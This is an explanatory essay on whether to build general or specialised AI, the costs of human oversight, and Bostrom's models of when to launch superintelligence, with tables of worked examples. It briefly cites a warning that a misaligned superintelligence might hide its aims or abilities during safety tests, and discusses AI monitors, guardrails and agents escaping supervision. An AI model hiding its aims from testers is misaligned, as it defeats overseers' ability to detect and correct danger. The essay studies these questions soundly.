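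A proposal from Princeton, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), has a similar structure but a different purpose. It calls for "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one domain. Developers would train a medical model, for example, on exercises generated from an explicit map of how diseases, genes and drugs are related. If asked about a new medicine, a small general model would pass the chemistry to one specialist and the regulations to another, then combine their answers. Only the models needed for a question would run, perhaps on a phone. Belova and colleagues argue for this design mainly on grounds of cost, energy use and depth of reasoning.

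Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would keep both high intelligence and high generality but remove the system's goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design "Scientist AI". One part of it proposes theories that could explain the data, and another part uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

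(probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−*L*),

where *L* is the theory's length in bits. If two theories explain the data equally well but one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The system then averages over the theories. Suppose two equally weighted theories about a drug imply a 20% and a 0% risk of liver damage. The system reports a risk of 10%, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on the reassuring theory and report none.

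A Scientist AI would remember nothing from one question to the next. Researchers could use it to plan experiments, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Building it may be the hardest part. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced that a team led by Bengio had produced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in theory and practice, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents.

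Bengio and colleagues describe how a predictor with no goals could become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have ordinary software carry out each answer. They propose having a second copy of the system withhold dangerous answers, but say technical measures would not be enough without laws.

### The argument for generality

The case for building a single general system depends on four premises, and often on a fifth that its advocates leave unstated:

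1. Valuable problems cross the boundaries between fields.
2. One general system costs less than many specialised ones.
3. Skill in one field helps in others.
4. Competition turns tools into agents, because agents are more useful.
5. A general system will do what people want, at little extra cost.

One argument for general AI is that some problems cross fields. A city that wants to prevent deaths in heatwaves, for example, needs to know about weather, medicine, buildings and law. An objection is that people already solve such problems by dividing them among specialists, and specialised AI systems could do the same.

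Consulting specialists works when someone knows which ones to consult. It works less well for finding connections nobody has noticed, as was once the case with the link between a bacterial defence system and gene editing. Someone who knows only one of the two fields is unlikely to see such a link. Drexler's proposal could include a service that looks for connections, but that service would need very broad knowledge. This is a good argument for having general ability somewhere in the system, but not for giving it to an agent that acts alone.

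**Cost.** Suppose it costs *G* to train a general system and *S* to train each of *n* specialised ones, and that each answer costs *g* from the general system and *s* from a specialised one. For *Q* questions, the general system is cheaper if

*G* + *gQ* < *nS* + *sQ*.

If a general system costs $1 billion to train and 200 specialised ones cost $10 million each, the general system saves $1 billion in training. But if each of its answers costs 1 cent and a specialised system's costs 0.1 cents, that saving is gone after about 111 billion questions. A billion people asking ten questions a week would reach that total in about 11 weeks, while doctors asking about a rare disease would never reach it.

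These prices are invented, but they show why general systems are cheaper for a wide range of unusual problems and specialised ones are cheaper for tasks that people repeat constantly. Developers can also make a specialised model cheaply by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large general one. Somebody then has to build the general system first, though the public might only ever use the specialised ones.

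Belova and colleagues argue that language models reason deeply only in subjects with strict rules, such as mathematics and coding, and that the skill does not carry over well to other fields. AI's biggest achievements of 2026 were in mathematics, which fits this argument. But general-purpose models also designed proteins that worked in the laboratory, so at least some of their ability is useful well outside those subjects.

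Drexler's objection is better, because it holds even if skill does transfer. A translator needs some knowledge of medicine, law and cricket to translate documents about them, but does not need to practise any of them. Developers can therefore train a system on many subjects and still limit it to one task.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs limited to giving advice will lose out to AIs that act, because people want results. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination without having to drive. A person who must approve each action also slows the system down. If a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, then speeding up the software can at most double the overall speed.

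Gwern also cites the history of chess contests in which people and computers play as teams. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system can learn more from a hundred experiments it chooses itself than from a hundred chosen in advance. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof concerns only the best possible performance and does not show that anyone could build such an agent and keep it under control. Bengio and colleagues also think that a system without goals could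 gain much of the learning advantage by predicting which experiment would reduce uncertainty most and leaving people to run it.

Drexler disputes that the point about speed applies to important decisions that are made slowly. Reacting first is an advantage in missile defence and financial trading, but a government revising its energy policy has months. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a minister could choose among them in an afternoon. Drexler's reply is less convincing for a company whose rivals let AI set thousands of prices a day.

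Gwern's premise is best understood as a prediction about what companies will build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same prediction, saying that AI companies are trying to turn their systems into agents because doing so makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares still want a ban. If every trading firm had to keep a person in control, none would lose business to a rival by doing so. The premise does imply that tool AI would not last without enforcement, which is why Aguirre's plan relies on governments.

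**Alignment.** A very capable general system that pursues the wrong aims could leave people worse off than a few limited tools that work as intended. Some critics therefore say that the argument for generality takes alignment for granted. Drexler thinks a single general agent would be especially hard to align, because its goals would have to motivate every useful action and no harmful ones, whereas a translation service only has to translate correctly.

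Advocates such as Shah and colleagues support advanced AI only with proper precautions, so they can't claim that one general system is cheaper than many limited ones until they know what those precautions cost. Limited systems need precautions too. Drexler warns that many services working together could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. A perfectly obedient system could also help a terrorist, and Bengio and colleagues list the design of bioweapons among the possible misuses of the system they propose.

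### Three cases from biology and medicine

AlphaFold is the best evidence that specialised AI could deliver the same benefits as more general systems. Biologists had been trying to predict protein structures for about half a century before AlphaFold, which could do almost nothing else, largely solved the problem.

AlphaFold had advantages that are rare in medicine. The question it addressed was precise, and biologists already had many known protein structures to train it on and a blind contest to test it. Weather forecasters have similar advantages, with decades of records and a new test every day. To build a system like AlphaFold for reversing ageing, researchers would need data on many people whose ageing a treatment had reversed, and there are none. People also had to choose AlphaFold's problem and put it into a form that a program could learn.

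Protein design now combines general and specialised AI. The GPT-6 and Claude models that designed proteins relied on specialised programs. Experts using the same programs could probably have found many of the same proteins, but more slowly. The general models therefore saved time and labour, but it is not clear that they made anything newly possible.

A cancer programme is a harder test for specialised systems because its parts depend on one another. Suppose biologists find that blocking a certain protein stops tumours in patients with a rare mutation. The molecule that blocks it best has to be stored at −70°C, which only a few large hospitals can do, and they have too few patients with the mutation for a trial. A slightly weaker molecule that keeps in an ordinary fridge could reach patients years sooner. A system that only designs molecules would not choose the weaker one unless someone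 gave it information about the hospitals.

Such conflicts become more likely as the number of specialised systems grows, because *n* systems have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Three systems have three pairs, and ten have 45. A person or another system has to understand enough about biology, trials and manufacturing to notice these conflicts.

Soares warns that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In reply, Drexler proposes that separate systems develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and manage the project, while people oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. The law already requires much of this oversight.

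The system managing the project would need to be general but might not need to be superhuman. A competent human manager could spot the storage problem, and Aguirre would allow general systems at about human level. The case for a single superhuman agent is stronger if the best treatment depends on subtle connections among all the parts, which no human manager could see even with expert advice.

Nobody has run a whole cancer programme either way, so there is no direct comparison. A smaller comparison may soon be possible. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, and use the results to begin another round. Researchers could give the same problem and budget to one of these systems and to a team of people with specialised tools.

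### What people would lose without autonomy

AI that could only answer questions would still provide many of the benefits. A correct diagnosis helps a patient just as much if a doctor decides what to do about it, and a proof, a flood forecast, a maths lesson or a drug design is just as useful if people decide how to use it. The losses would be greater in work that needs constant quick reactions, such as driving, and in projects with thousands of small steps.

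If each stage of a project takes time *t* and a person then needs time *h* to approve the next one, human supervision makes the project take (*t* + *h*)/*t* times as long. The table gives some invented but plausible examples.

| Work | Length of a stage | Time for approval | Length of project compared with no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a computer program | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 times |
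| Running a large simulation | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1.08 times |
| Testing new proteins in a laboratory | 3 weeks | 1 day | 1.05 times |
| Running one phase of a clinical trial | 2 years | 2 weeks | 1.02 times |

Approval would add the least delay in medicine, where advocates of advanced AI expect some of the greatest benefits, because medical research already has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. It would add the most delay in software, including AI research, where people who worry about AI improving itself too quickly might welcome it.

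Supervision also takes up people's attention, which could be the more serious limit. If a million copies of a system each reached one important decision an hour, they would produce 24 million decisions a day. Checking them all would take 480,000 reviewers if each could properly check 50 a day. Drexler's solution is to distinguish taking part in the work, which has to delay every step, from setting its goals and watching for danger, which don't. A scientist could approve a month's plan and then intervene if monitoring showed a problem, but the system would have considerable autonomy for that month.

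People also tend to check a system's work less carefully as they come to trust it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer and less thorough as AI wrote more of the code. A company could start with a supervised tool and end up with an unsupervised agent without anyone deciding to make the change.

How much Aguirre's proposal would delay cures depends mostly on what people would still have to do. If they only approved plans, 20 years of laboratory research might take 21. But if they still had to do about half of their current research tasks, a tenfold speed-up would be impossible under Jones's model, however good the tools were. Aguirre wants people "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does, which suggests that they would do more than approve plans.

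### Doubts about general intelligence itself

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether general intelligence is as valuable as both sides of this dispute assume. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out roughly three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites research that found that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

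His central claim is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the whole species, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would have this problem, because any great power to change the world can have unforeseen consequences.

Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because it sets one species against a group of related ones. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years. Klotz acknowledges that the long-lived groups are survivors among many that died out. He takes most seriously the objection that intelligence can prevent extinction, and replies that no species has yet done so. That is true, but in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, a feat that required intelligence.

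Klotz measures value mainly by how long a species lasts, whereas advocates of AI mostly promise benefits to individuals. Someone with cancer gains nothing from belonging to a species that will exist in 100 million years. Klotz grants that intelligence can be valuable in other ways, and mainly disputes the assumption that its value is obvious. The advocates' best arguments do not need that assumption because they start from particular benefits. His argument also does not clearly favour specialised AI, since a narrow program that designs proteins could also help someone design a toxin.

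*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical criticism that AGI is a poor goal for researchers because the term creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports its contract with Microsoft defined it as systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profit. The paper also argues that vague goals lead to bad science, because it is hard to design an experiment that could disprove a claim about "general intelligence".

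They also describe a problem they call "generality debt", in which people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a hospital might buy a general assistant without deciding whether it may recommend doses. Doctors would soon ask it about doses, but nobody would have tested it on them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly among them, and give other disciplines and affected communities a say in choosing them. They think AGI would crowd out other goals even if it were better defined, because much of its appeal lies in offering a single vision for the whole field.

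Results since then support only part of this. AlphaFold shows how much a precise goal can achieve. But companies explicitly trying to build AGI produced the general models that proved famous theorems in 2026, so they made real progress despite a badly defined goal. These results support funding several approaches, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, but give little reason to stop building general systems.

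## The cost of waiting, measured in lives

If advanced AI would save lives, then slowing it down to make it safer means that some people will die whom it could have saved. Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay would still be justified. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He also says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

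About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so forgoing superintelligence is not safe either. He compares the choice to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

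### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die of accidents and other causes, but only after 1,400 years on average.

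If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than people have now. If AI left ageing untreated and raised life expectancy only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. If each of those years were also twice as good as a year now, it would be 67%.

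In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader took the model to imply that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out important matters such as who gains and how much people value extra years.

The limit applies to the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence, one with the wrong aims, might not kill everyone, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher still. But another reader pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by leaving many of them in permanent servitude. If half of all catastrophes meant 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 65%.

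### How long to wait

In practice, developers can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t*∗ = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where

- *t*∗ is the best wait in years, and ln is the natural logarithm;
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%;
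- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%;
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18%, and the extra 2% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 28 years on average. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 1,120 years on average (80% of 1,400). That is an average loss of 28 years, or 27 after counting the year they live while waiting. The gain barely exceeds the loss, so the best wait is only about 8 months.

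If the initial risk is 5%, waiting a year would gain 7 years of life and lose about 32, so it is better to launch at once. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year would gain 70 years of life and lose about 17. In that case, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60, a year's wait at 20% risk would gain 1.2 years and lose only 0.2, because the year people live while waiting would then be a large part of what they have to gain. The best wait would become almost 11 years.

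The table gives worked examples from the formula, all with the risk falling by 10% a year.

| Life expectancy after launch | Wait at 5% initial risk | Wait at 20% | Wait at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | None | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | None | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 1,400 years | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A billion years | None | 5 months | 9.1 years |

At 20% risk, the case for launching within months therefore depends on radical life extension, and on people having no other way to get it. Beyond a few centuries, the exact lifespan hardly matters. A forum reader objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have led to an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that even a billion years would not have that effect in his fuller models. The last row shows that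 the same is true in the simple model.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

The fuller models add three features of how people value their lives. The table shows the waits Bostrom calculates as he adds each in turn, again with the risk falling by 10% a year.

| Model | Wait at 20% initial risk | Wait at 50% | Wait at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing formula alone | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
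| With future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting gives a year of life less weight the further away it is. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years about 18, so success would less than double the value of the life people already expect. In the now-or-never model, discounting lowers the limit from 97% to 44%.

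The better life would be after launch, the sooner it is worth launching, but only up to a point. At 50% risk and with the same discounting, it would be worth waiting about 3.6 years even if life after launch were infinitely good, because waiting improves the chance of getting that life. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to launch sooner rather than later, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

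Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To reflect this, he makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that length then adds only 67% to its value, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Even with this caution, if the initial risk is 50%, the best launch date in this version of the model comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

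### Who gains from an early launch

A healthy 20-year-old has little chance of dying during a 15-year wait for a safer launch of advanced AI, but many 85-year-olds would die before it came. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

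This conclusion depends partly on what makes someone badly off. On one view, which he calls the "full cup", a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. The best launch date would therefore be much later.

He disagrees, arguing that more years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it cannot show how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

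People also care about their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The simpler model assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build AGI, so safety researchers must work on weaker systems. The second begins when developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work, so he expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns.

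In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the second phase, then 25% a year for a year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. With the 5% rate, a risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years, so most of the reduction comes early. If AGI became available today, the best pause would be 1.3 years at an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

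The model also gives a reason to hurry through the first phase, because research goes faster once the real system exists. He sums up this approach of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year until then. If developers could speed up the work without limit, the best plan would be to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

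This advice assumes that building AGI in a hurry adds no danger beyond the loss of years of safety research, and that studying the finished system reveals its dangers. Both assumptions may be wrong. Häggström warns, in a criticism of Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its abilities. If it did, months of reassuring tests could leave the risk almost unchanged.

Bostrom models imperfect tests in a version where developers do not know the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk would therefore fail almost every time. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. If both seemed equally likely at first and the risk stayed constant, three passes in a row would raise the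 probability of the 10% risk only from 50% to 59%.

When tests are available, the best plan is to let their results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance. In one scenario, this raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

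### How fast safety improves

The best date depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. At an initial risk of 50%, the simple timing model gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, while very fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe. The longest waits lie between the two. They can be much longer when the initial risk is higher. At 95%, with the risk falling by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The paper's table has 14.3, a misprint that a forum reader found by programming the model.)

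If research makes no progress, the best choice depends on how people value the future, so two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to launch today or never. Without discounting, it is best to launch at once even at 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years. With a 3% discount rate, it is best never to launch at 50% risk.

### How many people die during the wait

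The timing model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live because the model spreads the risk of death evenly over every year, while most people die late in life.

Using the real death rate makes a large difference when the risk is moderate. At a 20% risk, waiting a year still gains 28 years of expected life, but it loses only about 7 years instead of 27. The best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months, even with 1,400 years of life to gain and a death rate that rises as today's population ages. At this level of risk, using the real death rate matters more than discounting, quality of life or aversion to risk.

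Hundreds of millions of people would still die because of a ten-year delay if a launch today would have saved them. The correction makes those deaths no less important, but it shows that reducing the risk of killing everyone is worth a much longer wait than the simple model implies.

### Life extension from other sources

Bostrom accepts that waiting much longer would be justified if weaker AI or ordinary medicine produced an effective treatment for ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be about the same as their risk over less than ten years now.

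He also calculates how long the best pause would be if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became possible, before anyone launched it. With an initial risk of 50% and AGI available today, it would increase from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%.

But he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. A forum reader objected that he examines safety progress in great detail while leaving out the probability of the one development that he admits could change the answer most. The omission matters even in the now-or-never model. Suppose ordinary medicine would eventually give people the same 1,400 years. The highest risk at which launching now would raise life expectancy then depends on when the treatment would arrive:

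| When ordinary medicine would bring the same lifespans | Highest risk worth taking now |
|---|---|
| Never | 97% |
| In 60 years | 75% |
| In 30 years | 51% |
| In 10 years | 21% |

These worked examples use the model's own death rate, so they overstate how many people would die before the treatment arrived. More realistic death rates would lower the limits for 10 and 30 years.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to justify a longer wait, but he gave no numbers. He noted that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might help, and he counts this as another reason to pause late, after such AI exists.

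Readers also asked about cryonics, the preservation of people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that someone can revive them later. If it worked, many people who died during a delay would not be lost for good. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles.

He added that, besides ageing, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people before superintelligence arrives, even if humanity eventually recovered. He thinks that if people were safe from both ageing and such catastrophes, their interests would favour much slower and more cautious development.

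### If the biology disappoints

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could reverse ageing. He cites earlier writing, including Amodei's forecast for biology, but does not examine the obstacles. Even Häggström, who strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusions, thinks the prospects for radical life extension "look excellent" if developers can build an aligned superintelligence.

Another assumption in the models is that death rates fall on the day of launch. Yet Bostrom says weaker AI probably would not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence's treatments would face some of the same delays. This inconsistency has little effect on the best launch date, because life expectancy would still be about 1,100 years if treatments took ten years to reach people after launch.

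Unequal access could matter far more. One forum reader suggested that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires might get the treatment. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which would not justify even a tiny risk of killing everyone. If one person in ten got it, the average would rise to 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model would be 77%.

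Doubt about whether such life extension is biologically possible weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence could extend life to 1,400 years, and that otherwise it would raise life expectancy to 60. Life expectancy would still average 194 years. At a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the timing formula gives a wait of 2.6 years, compared with 8 months if the treatment were certain to work. Even with a one in a hundred chance, the wait is 7.9 years, still shorter than the 10.8 years with no chance.

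That may be a reason to distrust the simple formula, since under it a remote chance of an enormous lifespan can justify a large risk to everyone's life. Someone who discounts distant years or dislikes risk would give that chance much less weight.

### How a pause could backfire

The models treat the launch date as something that one person could set. In reality, companies and governments want different things, and an attempt to slow AI down could make matters worse. Bostrom lists many ways in which this might happen:

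- A pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help. Warnings that go unheeded could have a similar effect if no disaster follows.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- Development moves to secret projects, less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the military.
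- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends and people have had less time to adapt to weaker systems.
- The campaign for a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries. It could also polarise the public, or lead AI companies to play down the risks.
- The world remains exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
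- Governments build a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it, because governments could decide every year to wait a little longer. The people in charge at any given time might also be mostly healthy and not very old, which would give them a personal interest in waiting.

One forum reader replied that several of these outcomes would come from failed pauses, not successful ones. For example, a pause that covered chips and algorithms would not lead to a sudden leap when it ended. The reader also argued that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. These are fair replies to the claim that a pause must backfire, but they don't show that governments would design one well. Bostrom gives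 no probabilities for the outcomes, and he acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

The dangers also depend on who pauses:

| Who pauses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | Needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up | May be too short to help |
| One government | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and a ban that lasts too long |
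| Most of the world, by treaty | Leaves fewer places for development to continue | Cheating, or a permanent ban with oppressive enforcement |

He finds the first relatively attractive, but says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That is often shorter than the 1.3-year pause that works best in many of his scenarios. The leading developer would therefore need its rivals to stop too, just when they were close to AGI and had the most to gain by continuing.

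Clark, in *Import AI 445*, suggests that critics might compare this plan to catching a falling knife, where you get hurt if you reach too early and miss if you reach too late. Agreeing on the pause in advance could make the timing easier. In Bostrom's example, closely matched American and Chinese projects could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

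## Risk, future generations and consent

Bostrom's timing models count only the interests of people alive today. On this person-affecting view, human extinction is a disaster because it would kill about 8 billion people. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, extinction is far worse because it would also prevent every later life. Adopting the impersonal view changes the best time to launch superintelligence by decades or even centuries.

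### Astronomical waste

Bostrom set out the impersonal argument more than twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by settling other star systems later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so if people live for a century, humanity would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives for each second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

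Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. He sums up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, so a century's delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

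Bostrom's 2026 formula gives a wait of 8 months if the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who valued every year of a billion-year future equally, and saw no other threat to humanity, would wait about 160 years, until the risk was roughly one in 100 million.

But the impersonal view does not support a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can achieve. If humanity could reach other stars only with advanced AI, never building it would waste nearly as much potential as extinction would.

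The argument also depends on disputed moral premises: that creating a happy life is good in itself, that the value of lives adds up, and that lives in the distant future count about as much as present ones. Discounting the future by 3% a year would reduce the 10 million years to about four months. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but many economists use it.

Häggström finds the 2026 paper's focus on living people "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom. But Bostrom had argued in his 2003 paper that people who hold a person-affecting view should care about speed. If there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to share in an enormous future, they have a lot to gain from its coming within their lifetimes. The two papers' recommendations differ mainly because they consider different people's interests.

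### Danger while waiting and danger at launch

Someone who cares above all about humanity's survival could still want superintelligence soon, as protection against bioweapons, war and other dangers. This argument depends on the difference between background risk and transition risk.

Background risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers accumulates while people wait to launch superintelligence. If these dangers together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the chance that they do so within a century is about 9.5%. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off transition risk, which waiting does not increase and safety research during the wait can reduce.

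Binder published a simple rule in 2021 for balancing the two, which Bostrom summarises. If *h* is the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) is the risk of a launch after *t* years, humanity's chance of surviving both is

*e*^(−*ht*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)].

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch but raises the chance that the launch is safe. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a yearly rate equal to the background risk.

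If a launch risk of 20% falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, that wait is clearly worthwhile. After 29 years, the launch risk is about 0.9%, and waiting another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by only about 0.1%, which no longer outweighs the background risk, so that is the best time to launch. The table shows the best wait for other background risks.

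| Yearly background risk | Launch risk at the best moment | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an upper estimate of 1 in 870,000, from earlier research, for the danger from natural causes such as asteroids. Almost all the urgency must therefore come from dangers that people create.

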